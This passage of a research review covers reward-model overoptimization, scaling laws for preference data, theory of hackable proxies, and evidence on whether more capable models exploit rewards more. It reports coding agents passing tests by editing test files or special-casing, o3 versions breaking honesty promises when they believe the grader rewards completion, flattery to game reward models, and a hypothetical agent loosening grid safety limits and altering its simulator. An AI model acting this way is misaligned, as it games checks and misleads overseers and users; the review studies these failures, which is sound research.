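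M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. The data give no information about any other response, so its expected utility is still μ, and choosing it gains nothing on average. The gain therefore can't exceed the average of Z. Here Z is the largest amount by which the utility of a compared response that could answer the prompt exceeds μ, or zero if none does.

There are at most 2pM such responses on average. Since e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t(R − μ)) over all of them, its average is at most (1 + 2pM) · e^(t²σ²/2). The exponential of an average never exceeds the average of the exponential, so taking logarithms gives

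t · gain ≤ log(1 + 2pM) + t²σ²/2

This is the earlier inequality with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, and the same choice of t completes the proof. Aouad and colleagues also show that a simple method comes within a constant factor of the combined limit. The method is to draw about e^K of the compared responses that fit the prompt and pick the highest-ranked one.

With full overlap between prompts (p = 1), increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises log(1 + 2M) from 7.1 to 13.3. The limit on the gain rises by about 37%, from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. If only 1% of responses suit any given prompt, the same increase raises the limit by 84%, from 2.3σ to 4.2σ. The extra comparisons help more in this case because the developer starts with so little relevant data.

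### The test with up to 300,000 comparisons

Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of M with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold judge compared them in 300 pairs per prompt. The researchers trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then applied best-of-N selection to 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 candidates per prompt, and recorded the highest gold score across all values of N.

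For the smallest reward model, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80% for a line in √M and 57% for a line in M. The pattern also held for the larger reward models and when Aouad and colleagues replaced best-of-N selection with an idealized version of KL-penalized training, which gives sampled responses more weight the higher they score. When they drew the labels from a Bradley–Terry judge, which changed 33.6% of the labels, the fit was looser, but √log M still explained about 95% of the variation.

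This is good evidence that returns to data diminish sharply, but weaker evidence for the √log M form. For the smallest reward model, log M explained 99.0% of the variation without label noise and fit slightly better than √log M with noise. The two curves have almost the same shape over this range. For the larger reward models with error-free labels, however, √log M fit better by a statistically significant margin.

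The experiment also doesn't confirm the size of the limit. Choosing the best of 8,192 candidates gives a KL divergence of about 8. With full overlap, log(1 + 2M) passes 8 at around 1,500 comparisons, after which K should set the limit and more data shouldn't raise it. But the measured gains kept growing up to 300,000 comparisons. They may have been well below the limit throughout, or the overlap between prompts may have been small. The second explanation is plausible because the smallest dataset covered only two prompts, so adding data meant adding new prompts. The gold scores also weren't quite bell-shaped. They had a longer tail on the bad side for all four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined.

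### What this means for a policy that can move further

A policy that can move further from its reference can reach better responses, but only if the developer knows which ones they are. For each K, the table shows the largest gain allowed and the fewest comparisons needed to keep a lack of data from reducing that maximum, assuming full overlap.

| KL budget K | Largest possible gain | Comparisons needed |
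|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.2σ | 74 |
| 10 | 4.5σ | 11,000 |
| 20 | 6.3σ | 240 million |
| 40 | 8.9σ | 10^17 |

Each additional unit of K multiplies the data needed by about 2.7, while the possible gain grows only with the square root of K. With an overlap of 1%, every number in the last column is a hundred times larger. These numbers are minimums, and the method that Aouad and colleagues use to approach the limit would need roughly their square.

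A larger K therefore widens the gap between what the policy could achieve and what the data can support. New abilities may also widen it by lowering p, if old comparisons are relevant to a smaller share of what the policy now does. The effect of p is modest in this model. With 300,000 comparisons, lowering p from 1 to 0.01 reduces the limit from 5.2σ to 4.2σ.

The theorem explains why true utility stops rising but not why it falls. Aouad and colleagues' ideal reward model scores each response by its expected utility given the data, so a response that nobody has compared gets an average score. The average score of the outputs a policy chooses then equals their average true utility, however hard the policy optimizes. Real reward models lack this guarantee and can give an unfamiliar output a very high score by accident. Missing information limits how far true utility rises, and the reward model's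 overconfidence about outputs the data don't cover causes the decline.

Fresh comparisons offer a way around part of this. Gao and colleagues consider k rounds of training, each with a new reward model fitted to the current policy's outputs. If a and b stay the same in every round and the distances add up, the gain becomes

gain = d · (a − b · log d + b · log k)

By this formula, the best distance and the gain at that distance both grow in proportion to k. That is far more optimistic than a law in which gain grows with √log M. The two differ because Aouad and colleagues treat every response as an independent draw, so finding a good one doesn't help in finding a better one. In real training, a policy that has learned to write good answers produces better candidates for the next round. Still, Gao and colleagues expect their formula to fail when k gets large, and a policy that is already good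 has less left to gain.

### Which judgments become easier to predict

Developers can also improve the reward model itself by giving it more parameters or training it on more comparisons. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) gives an early estimate of the gains in accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the reward model scores the preferred answer higher. For comparisons about helpfulness, ten times as much data added roughly 3.5 percentage points, and ten times as many parameters added 1.6 points. The same pattern didn't hold for a second dataset, on summaries.

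Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, worked on a much larger scale, training models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They treated the answer with more net votes as the preferred one and tested the models on three kinds of judgment.

In the first group of tests, the models had to spot planted factual errors and polished answers that were off-topic or incomplete. Models of every size kept improving with more data, which is encouraging because optimization tends to exploit these weaknesses. The second group used mathematics, programming and science questions with checkable answers. Only the 72-billion-parameter model improved on all of these. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two tests and got worse on some harder ones, and the smallest model didn't improve on any.

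The third group tested subjective preferences, using choices made by Chatbot Arena users, trained annotators and GPT-4. More training data didn't help models of any size. Wang and colleagues suggest that style is part of the reason. As training went on, their models relied less on length and formatting, while Arena users and GPT-4 often favored longer and more heavily formatted answers. After they adjusted for style, the largest model mostly beat the 7-billion-parameter one, but more training data still didn't help. The adjustment made little difference to the results on the trained annotators' choices, so style can't be the whole explanation.

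Subjective preferences may be predictable despite these results, because the models learned from one population's votes and had to predict other people's choices. More votes from StackExchange can't show how Arena users differ from StackExchange users. Large-scale training was still useful as a starting point. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their models on human preference datasets, accuracy on many important tests was more than 5% higher than for models fine-tuned without that training.

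The quality of the data can matter more than the size of the reward model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a collection of 40 million preference pairs, which people and language models together reduced to 26 million. A 1.7-billion-parameter reward model trained on the smaller set outperformed the best earlier 70-billion-parameter model on average across seven benchmarks.

### Does a more accurate reward model train a better policy?

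A reward model's accuracy is a good guide to how well it performs in best-of-N selection. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested 113 reward models on how often they pick the correct answer out of four. They also had each model choose the best of 16 answers to questions in areas such as mathematics, programming and factual knowledge. The correlation between the two results was 0.87.

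The results were different for reinforcement learning, where Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. Very poor reward models produced poor policies, but those with benchmark scores from about 50 to 68 gave nearly the same result. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the policy, because they had a different base model from the policy or had been trained on different kinds of prompts.

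In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation based on the difference between ordinal and cardinal information. Accuracy and the choice of the best of N answers depend only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the differences. If a reward model gives three typical answers scores of 0.501, 0.500 and 0.499, it may rank them perfectly, but training will barely push the policy from one to another.

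Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance of the reward model's scores to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of a thousand therefore makes the minimum time ten times longer. For a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every output, they also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with a very inaccurate one. Their experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters agree with this result. The variance also depends on which answers the policy tends to produce, so a reward model that works well for training one policy can work badly for another. That may be part of why Malik and colleagues found that the base model matters.

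Benchmarks can also become less informative as reward models improve. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse results after RLHF. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that above a RewardBench score of 90, a higher score didn't always give a better policy. The reward model's size was more informative in its experiments. Training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise scores by making answers longer, while training with a 72-billion-parameter one kept their length stable and gave the best results on Arena-Hard, even after an adjustment for style.

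*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found both patterns in creative writing. The reward models were language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters that read two stories and named the better one. Some answered immediately, and others wrote out their reasoning first. A 32-billion-parameter gold judge, trained on Reddit votes, labeled the reward models' training data and rated the resulting policies.

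Larger judges generally trained better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. At every size, judges that reasoned first agreed with the gold judge more often on human-written stories but usually trained worse policies. In seven of eight matched runs, the policy trained by the less accurate judge reached the higher peak. One version of a reasoning judge, with 79.2% accuracy, trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

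One run shows overoptimization. Between training steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating from the reasoning judge it was trained against rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating from the gold judge fell from 803 to 501. These are chess-style ratings on separate scales, so only the changes are comparable. Other runs never reached that stage. With a judge that answered without reasoning first, the weakest KL regularization that Raychev and colleagues tried gave the highest gold rating, so the policy could still benefit from moving further from its reference model.

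The comparison between the two kinds of judge has some weaknesses. Raychev and colleagues trained them with different methods, so reasoning may not be the cause of the difference. The gold judge also answered immediately and came from the same model family, which could favor policies trained by similar judges. When a different, larger model compared 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy, it chose the immediate-answer side 42 times, no better than chance.

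The policies also became repetitive. In one setting, the policy trained by the immediate-answer judge opened 94% of its stories with the same line at the point in training where its gold-judge rating peaked. A judge that sees only two stories for one prompt cannot detect repetition across prompts.

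## Whether more capable models exploit the reward more

Most of the overoptimization experiments varied the reward model and kept the policy the same size. A more capable policy might find a reward model's errors faster, but it might also do the task so well that it has little to gain from exploiting them. Experiments on how capability affects reward hacking, where a model raises its score at the expense of the true objective, have given conflicting results.

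### When a reward is safe to optimize

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues treat the training reward as a proxy for the true reward. A proxy is hackable if it and the true reward rank some two policies available to the model in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

In their example, a household robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 to the owner, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. This proxy is unhackable, because the room it leaves out is worth no more than either room it counts. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms.

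Suppose the robot then learns to clean a basement, also worth 1, and the proxy still counts only the attic and the bedroom. The proxy now ranks the attic alone above the kitchen and basement together, so one new ability has made a safe proxy hackable. Gaining abilities can't make a hackable proxy safe if the model keeps its old options, because any pair of policies that the proxy ranked wrongly is still available.

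Even with three rooms, the proxy becomes hackable if the robot can choose at random which rooms to clean. Cleaning the attic half the time scores higher than always cleaning the kitchen, although its true reward is half as large. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all randomized policies, any unhackable proxy must either give every policy the same score, which makes it useless, or rank all policies exactly as the true reward does.

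The proof describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. Total reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so each reward function increases fastest in one direction through the space of policies. If the proxy and the true reward have different directions, some small change to the policy raises one and lowers the other. Randomized policies can be adjusted slightly in every direction, so the model can make that change.

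If the list of policies is finite, that step may not lead to any policy on it. A finite list always allows a useful unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward, as long as the policies' frequencies don't all lie on one line. Skalse and colleagues stated this theorem without the condition about frequencies, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrected it. With only two policies, for instance, a proxy can only agree with the true reward, reverse it, or rate both policies the same. Skalse and colleagues construct the proxy by gradually changing the true reward toward one that would reverse some pair of policies. Just before the first reversal, the two policies in that pair tie, and a proxy that stops at the tie reverses nothing.

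A longer list of policies requires a more accurate proxy, because a smaller turn of the reward is enough to reverse the order of some pair. If ten policies lie at random in a plane, they form 45 pairs, and turning the reward by 4 degrees reverses one pair on average. With a thousand policies, 0.0004 degrees is enough. In the limit of a continuous range of policies, the proxy can have no error.

Language models choose their outputs at random, so the stricter theorem applies to them. It applies even to a single prompt with three possible answers, such as the contract summaries that Ana and Ben ranked in the same order. If Ana's utility is the true reward and Ben's is the proxy, the proxy is hackable even though it ranks every summary correctly, because Ana and Ben disagree about whether the middle summary is better than a coin toss between the other two. For m answers, an unhackable proxy can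 differ from the true utilities only in its zero point and unit, so m − 2 further numbers must be exactly right. Comparisons of single answers don't determine any of these numbers, even if the comparisons are error-free.

Restricting the policies doesn't help much. Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still holds when only policies that score close to the maximum, or only nearly deterministic policies, are allowed. It also holds under a KL cap if the reference policy gives every output some probability, because the policies close to it can still vary in every direction.

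But the definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A proxy counts as hackable even if its only error is tiny, or if training would never find the policies involved. Their example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. The proxy would leave out most of that policy's value, but there is no realistic concern that the robot would find it by accident.

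The size of a reward model's errors predicts harm better than the number of possible outputs does. If the model's score is within 0.05 of true utility for every output, a policy change that raises the average score can lower average utility by at most 0.1, however many outputs there are. New options are dangerous mainly when the reward model makes larger errors on them.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a less strict definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also uses. It covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward on the reference policy's behavior. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. For a language model, fully optimizing a hackable proxy would leave the model worse than it was before.

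### Why true reward can rise and then fall

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2023) uses the same picture to explain why a proxy can help at first and do harm later. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.) The possible policies form a solid with flat sides, like a cut gem. At first, training can move straight in the direction of the proxy, which also raises the true reward if the angle between the two is less than 90 degrees. When training reaches a side of the solid, it has to turn and follow that side, and the new direction may lower the true reward while still raising the proxy.

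Suppose a model has up to 10 units of effort to divide between accuracy and polish. A unit of accuracy is worth 2 and a unit of polish is worth 1, but the reward model swaps these values. The angle between the true and learned rewards is about 37 degrees. Starting from no effort, training adds two units of polish for every unit of accuracy until the model has used all 10 units, when true utility is 13.3. After that, training can raise the score only by replacing accuracy with polish, and true utility falls to 10 when all the effort goes to polish.

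Greater capability could mean that a model can put in more effort or use its effort in a new way. In the last row of the table, the model has learned to flatter the user, which the reward model scores at 3 per unit even though flattery has no real value.

| Model | Best possible utility | Peak during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units of effort | 20 | 13.3 | 10 |
| 20 units of effort | 40 | 26.7 | 20 |
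| 10 units of effort, can flatter | 20 | 6.7 | 0 |

Doubling the effort doubles the gap between the best possible utility and the final utility, but the user is still better off than before. Learning to flatter widens the gap by the same amount and leaves the user with nothing. An experiment that records only whether the gap grows can't distinguish these two cases.

Karwowski and colleagues measured how common such declines are in simulations of small artificial environments, such as grids, trees and random networks with up to 512 states. They drew a true reward and another reward at random, and used mixtures of the two as proxies. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 data points. That percentage depends on how they drew the rewards, so it isn't an estimate for language models. They also used the geometry to derive a rule for stopping training early that provably avoids the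 decline.

### Larger policies and learned rewards

Gao and colleagues briefly tested the effect of policy size by optimizing policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter reward model. The larger policy performed better overall but gained less from the optimization. They had expected the larger policy to overoptimize substantially faster, but the gold scores of both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between the reward model's score and the gold score was also nearly the same for both policies. A repeat with a 3-billion-parameter reward model gave similar results.

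The experiment covers only two policy sizes, and it compares the policies at equal distances from their reference policies. A larger policy might reach a given distance sooner, or change in different ways over that distance. Both policies can in principle write any text, so the larger one did not literally have more options. It gave good answers a higher probability from the start, which may be why it had less to gain.

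Raychev and colleagues used more policy sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and measured training in steps instead of KL divergence. With a judge that answered immediately, each larger policy got higher ratings from the gold judge. With a judge that reasoned first, the 8-billion-parameter policy had the highest peak but reached it at around step 130, whereas the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 320. The two smallest were still near their peaks when the recorded training ended.

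These results are consistent with those of Gao and colleagues. A larger policy may learn more from each step and so start to decline after fewer steps, even if the decline always begins at the same KL divergence. Raychev and colleagues say that larger policies may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, but that their curves don't identify the cause. A developer who trains a larger policy for the usual number of steps could therefore go past the peak, even though a shorter run would have produced a better model than before.

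Smaller models can also exploit simple errors more than larger ones. Rafailov and colleagues found that in DPO and related methods, smaller models relied more on answer length. In these methods the policy also serves as the implicit reward model, so a larger model may be better both at writing answers and at learning what the comparisons reward. Gao and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by keeping the reward model fixed.

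Enlarging the reward model along with the policy doesn't reliably protect it from exploitation. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters on pairs consisting of a good response and one written to exploit the reward model. The models scored the good response higher in 68% to 84% of pairs on average, and every model did poorly on at least one type of exploit. On hedge stripping, one such type, a 3-billion-parameter model scored the good response higher in only 21% of pairs. The 20-billion-parameter model did worse on most types than several smaller ones, including a different 3-billion-parameter model. The models came from different developers and differed in more than size, so this isn't a clean test of scale. The result does contrast with *Nemotron-Cascade*, where reward models that shared a training recipe became harder to exploit through length as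 they grew.

### Hand-written rewards with known flaws

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, got much less reassuring results with hand-written rewards. They used four simulated tasks: controlling cars in traffic, setting restrictions during a COVID outbreak, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine deliberately flawed proxy rewards. Some gave the right goals the wrong weights, some replaced a goal with a related measure, and one measured the right thing in only part of the road network.

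For each proxy, they trained agents whose parameter counts varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In five of the nine cases, larger agents got a lower true reward, and in four of those five the decline was sudden. They also tested three other kinds of capability, each in one environment.

| What increased | Where | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | All nine proxies | True reward fell for five |
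| Precision of actions | Traffic | Proxy stayed about the same, true reward fell |
| Training steps | Riverraid | True reward rose with the proxy, then fell |
| Accuracy of observations | COVID | Proxy stayed about the same, true reward fell slightly |

The test of precision comes closest to adding options and changing nothing else. Pan and colleagues rounded a car's acceleration to coarser or finer steps, and finer steps gave the agent more actions to choose from. With more actions, the agent's true reward fell and its proxy score did not improve. This result covers one proxy in one environment, but it shows that giving an agent more actions can do harm even without a larger network.

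The traffic task also shows the clearest sudden change in behavior. The true goal was to shorten the average commute as cars merged onto a highway, but the proxy was the cars' average speed. Smaller agents merged and slowed the highway traffic a little. Larger agents stopped their car on the ramp, which kept the many cars on the highway moving fast but left the merging car stuck. A developer who tested only the smaller agents would have seen no sign of this strategy.

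Larger agents did not lower the true reward when the proxy rewarded something that good play also required. In one Riverraid task, the proxy rewarded the agent for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger agents flew better and passed more checkpoints, so their scores rose too, though some agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level. The overall correlation between the two rewards was a poor predictor of a decline in true reward, because it was strongly positive for most of the proxies, including some that led to a decline.

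Differences in design could explain why Pan and colleagues found harm from larger policies and Gao and colleagues didn't. Pan and colleagues trained agents from scratch, with no reference policy to stay close to, and compared them after training. By then the larger agents had usually achieved a higher proxy score, so they had optimized harder. Gao and colleagues compared policies that had moved equally far from their starting points. The findings can both be true if size mainly affects how much a policy optimizes in a given run, and has less effect on how much harm a given amount of optimization does. The tasks also differed in whether larger agents could discover a completely new strategy, such as blocking the ramp.

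### Automatic tests

Much of the newer evidence comes from coding agents, which developers often train and evaluate with automatic tests. An agent can pass these tests by writing a correct program, but it may also be able to pass them by looking up the expected answers, handling only the tested cases, or changing the test files.

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) examined successive models on five sets of agent tasks and counted passes that involved a confirmed violation. The rate of such passes generally rose from one release to the next, but fell with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The rate also depends on how many exploits a task allows, and the models didn't all have the same access to the internet or to a project's past versions. The paper therefore treats the trend as a description of these releases, not as a property of the models.

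Stronger models hacked less on other benchmarks. *SpecBench* (2026) gives coding agents a set of visible tests and then measures how much worse their programs do on hidden ones. Nearly all the models did well on the visible tests and all did worse on the hidden ones, but the drop was smaller for stronger models. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of tasks without using any exploits, while GPT-4o completed 79.5% and used exploits 0.9% of the time. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest exploit rate, 13.9%.

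Models can cheat less often on a fixed set of tasks even as they become more likely to cheat when stuck. Suppose one model solves 80% of tasks honestly and cheats on a quarter of the rest, or 5% overall. Its successor solves 95% honestly and cheats on half of the rest, or only 2.5% overall, although it is twice as likely to cheat when stuck. If developers then give the successor harder tasks, of which it can solve only 60% honestly, and it still cheats on half of the rest, it will cheat on 20% overall.

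There is some evidence for this explanation. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) placed exploits in text-based games and tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For most models and games, the hacking rate rose steadily with difficulty. Instructions to obey the rules reduced hacking but did not stop it, and agents that could remember earlier games tended to cheat again after cheating once. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that hacking declined with capability among Anthropic's reasoning models, but cautions that the hacking may have moved to harder tasks outside the benchmark. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 hacked more often when the problem was ambiguous.

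Model size and reward quality also have separate effects. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found less hacking as models grew to 32 billion parameters, but the largest model still did badly under the weaker of two rewards. Even with the better reward, which took the correct answer into account, its hacking rate was 11.9%.

Releases differ in much more than capability. Developers see reports of cheating and train their next models to avoid it, so a fall in cheating between two releases may reflect that training. The reversal with GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 at least shows that hacking doesn't have to increase as models improve.

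### Learning to aim at the grader

A model can exploit one flaw in a reward without knowing anything about how it is graded. A more general strategy is to work out what the grader wants and do that, which Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that aims at the grader's approval behaves identically to one that aims at the developer's goal whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. Collecting more rewards in such cases doesn't help distinguish between the two.

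To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed by training two copies of a model on different invented documents. One copy learned that its grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then got a coding task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. If the model acts on what it believes the grader rewards, the first copy should break its promise more often. They didn't put these beliefs in the prompt because a capable model might recognize that it was being tested and respond to that.

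One experiment applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded.

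A broader test used 14 coding evaluations and beliefs about harmless matters of style, such as whether to use double quotes. On average, later versions again sided more with the grader. The results changed comparatively little during training when the documents described a conflict between two other parties, which suggests that the later versions hadn't simply become more responsive to documents in general. But the strength of the trend varied between evaluations, and all these versions came from a single training run.

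Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. In gpt-oss-120b, an open model with 120 billion parameters, this training raised the average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and didn't find the effect. This was a course project on one model, so it casts little doubt on the o3 results, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking. The amount and variety of the training may matter.

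Training on a variety of tasks may encourage reward-seeking, because a strategy that works on every task is rewarded more often than one that works on only one kind. Suppose training multiplies a strategy's odds by a million if it is rewarded on every task. With only one kind of task, a trick specific to that task gets the full factor of a million. With ten equally common kinds and the same total amount of training, the trick is rewarded a tenth of the time, and its odds rise only by a factor of about 4. Reward-seeking, which aims at the grader, works on all ten kinds and still gets the factor of a million. If the trick starts at odds of 1 in 100 and reward-seeking at 1 in 10,000, the trick ends up with higher odds when there is one kind of task, but reward-seeking does when there are ten.

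Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) develops a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at the start. Both papers describe what selection should favor, but neither establishes how varied a real model's training has to be for reward-seeking to become dominant.

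If they are right, a common remedy could backfire. When a model learns the wrong goal, developers often add more varied examples on which that goal would score badly. Højmark and colleagues point out that a competent reward-seeker would score well on the new examples too, so the added variety would remove narrow tricks but leave the more general strategy of seeking reward in place.

A model's repertoire also limits which traits can spread. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies traits that become more common even though the reward doesn't target them. It uses the Price equation, which biologists developed to describe natural selection. For a short stretch of idealized training, the equation gives

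rate of change in a trait = covariance of the trait with the reward

Suppose a share q of outputs have the trait, and they score Δ higher on average than the rest. The covariance is then q(1 − q)Δ. If no output has the trait, it can't spread, however well the reward model would score it. If a new ability raises q from one in a million to one in a hundred, the trait initially spreads about 10,000 times faster. A serious flaw in a reward model may therefore have no effect until a policy starts producing outputs that exploit it.

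### How far the evidence applies to comparisons

The theorem of Skalse and colleagues and the geometric analysis of Karwowski and colleagues apply to any reward function, whether a person wrote it or a neural network learned it from comparisons, but the experimental results are harder to generalize from one kind of reward to the other.

A hand-written proxy keeps the same flaw throughout training, but a developer can update a reward model with comparisons of the policy's latest outputs. If larger agents had blocked the ramp under a learned reward, people could have compared that behavior with ordinary merging and corrected the score. Pan and colleagues' results are therefore most relevant to mistakes that judges make consistently, because more comparisons would repeat those mistakes and a better policy may exploit them more effectively.

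The falling rates of cheating on automatic tests are also weak evidence that more capable models exploit learned rewards less. A correct program gets the maximum score by passing every test, so a model that can write one gains nothing by cheating. A reward model's scores usually have no such maximum, so even a model that can write an excellent answer may score higher by adding flattery.

The reward-seeking results may transfer better, because Højmark and colleagues count a reward model as a grader, and predicting its preferences can raise reward on every prompt it scores. But the o3 run focused on capabilities, and its results don't show how strongly training on comparisons would have the same effect. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) offers indirect evidence from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It measured how well models represent what an evaluator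 will accept, and instruction-trained models scored higher than their base models. Instruction training often includes RLHF. The score rose from 0.62 to 0.74 for Qwen, from 0.60 to 0.68 for OLMo and from 0.65 to 0.82 for Llama 3.

These models didn't necessarily cheat more. The paper suggests that safety training can partly suppress hacking in a model that understands its evaluator well. In its tests of different model sizes in one coding environment, visible hacking appeared only once models were large enough to show this understanding. A developer who relies on comparisons would have particular trouble noticing when hacking starts, because a model that can predict which flaws a judge will miss can produce answers the judge prefers for the wrong reasons.

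## How much information a safe objective needs when an agent can reach many outcomes

When an agent runs a company's software for a year, nobody knows in advance which outcomes are possible. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a minimum number of bits that a reward must convey about its designer's preferences before such an agent can safely maximize it. A comparison supplies at most one bit, so at least that many comparisons are needed.

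### An agent that knows the world but not what its designer wants

In this model, an outcome is everything that follows from deploying the agent, such as the full record of future requests, data and logs. The environment determines how likely each policy is to produce each outcome. The designer has a true reward between −1 and 1 for every outcome, but gives the agent only a proxy, written without knowledge of the environment. The agent then learns exactly how the environment works and chooses the policy with the highest average proxy reward. Both rewards are consequentialist, meaning they depend only on the outcome, not on how the agent brought it about.

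Marklund and colleagues measure what the proxy conveys by its mutual information with the true reward, which is the average number of bits by which knowing the proxy reduces uncertainty about the true reward. If the designer sends k bits and the agent builds the proxy from them, k can't be smaller than the mutual information. Letting the message length vary could save only about 23 bits on average for a proxy that has to contain 2.3 million bits.

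To define catastrophe, they use two baselines:

- The contemporary value is the best average true reward of any policy chosen without information about the environment or the true reward. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless.
- The primordial value is the best average true reward when an agent that knows the environment fully optimizes a reward unrelated to what the designer wants. A superintelligent robot that maximized the output of an untrained network might rearrange the world into something nobody would recognize.

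A catastrophe is an average true reward below a safety threshold that lies between these baselines. The word can mislead, because the threshold can be as high as the contemporary value. How bad it is to fall below the threshold depends on how far apart the baselines are.

One example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. An agent that does nothing preserves the current value, and one that acts at random would struggle to get a code change accepted. Suppose the proxy objective rewards fewer outages and more passed simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so a very capable agent could loosen the safety limits that trigger them and alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. The proxy score would improve while the risk of a huge blackout grew. The designer could patch this flaw after noticing it, but there are too many possible flaws to list in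 advance.

### Why the designer needs a contingency plan

The main theorem gives the minimum information for an agent that stays above the safety threshold:

mutual information ≥ (1/a) · D(t, b)

Here t is the safety threshold and b is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the reward behind it. D is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability t and one that lands heads with probability b:

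D(t, b) = t · log₂(t/b) + (1 − t) · log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b))

The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability that an agent who knows the environment can bring it about, averaged over the environments the designer considers possible. In the formula, a is the highest attainability of any outcome. The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are drawn independently from one distribution and are unrelated to what the agent will be able to attain.

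Marklund and colleagues explain the formula with a simple case. Each outcome is either safe (reward 1) or unsafe (reward 0). Suppose one outcome in a hundred is safe and one in a million is attainable. Most policies are harmless, like the one that makes the robot fall over, even though most outcomes are unsafe. The designer must score every outcome before anyone knows which are attainable, and the agent then brings about the attainable outcome with the highest score.

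When one outcome in a hundred is safe, naming a safe one takes only log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. If the agent has to end up safe only half the time, D(0.5, 0.01), or about 2.3 bits, is enough. But the agent will almost certainly be unable to reach the outcome the designer names, so the designer needs a long list of alternatives.

Suppose the outcomes are sorted at random into a million groups, and a later draw decides which group the agent can reach. The agent's average reward is then the share of groups in which the proxy's top-scoring outcome is safe. Raising this share to one half takes at least 2.3 bits per group. Information about one group reveals nothing about another, so the total is at least 2.3 million bits. Concentrating on some of the groups would not lower the total. Making the top-scoring outcome certain to be safe in half of the groups and ignoring the rest would take an average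 of 3.3 bits per group across all groups.

The table gives the minimum for a threshold of 0.5.

| Attainability a | b = 0.1 | b = 0.01 | b = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 bits | 2.3 bits | 9 bits |
| One in a thousand | 740 | 2,300 | 9,000 |
| One in a million | 740,000 | 2.3 million | 9 million |
| One in a billion | 740 million | 2.3 billion | 9 billion |

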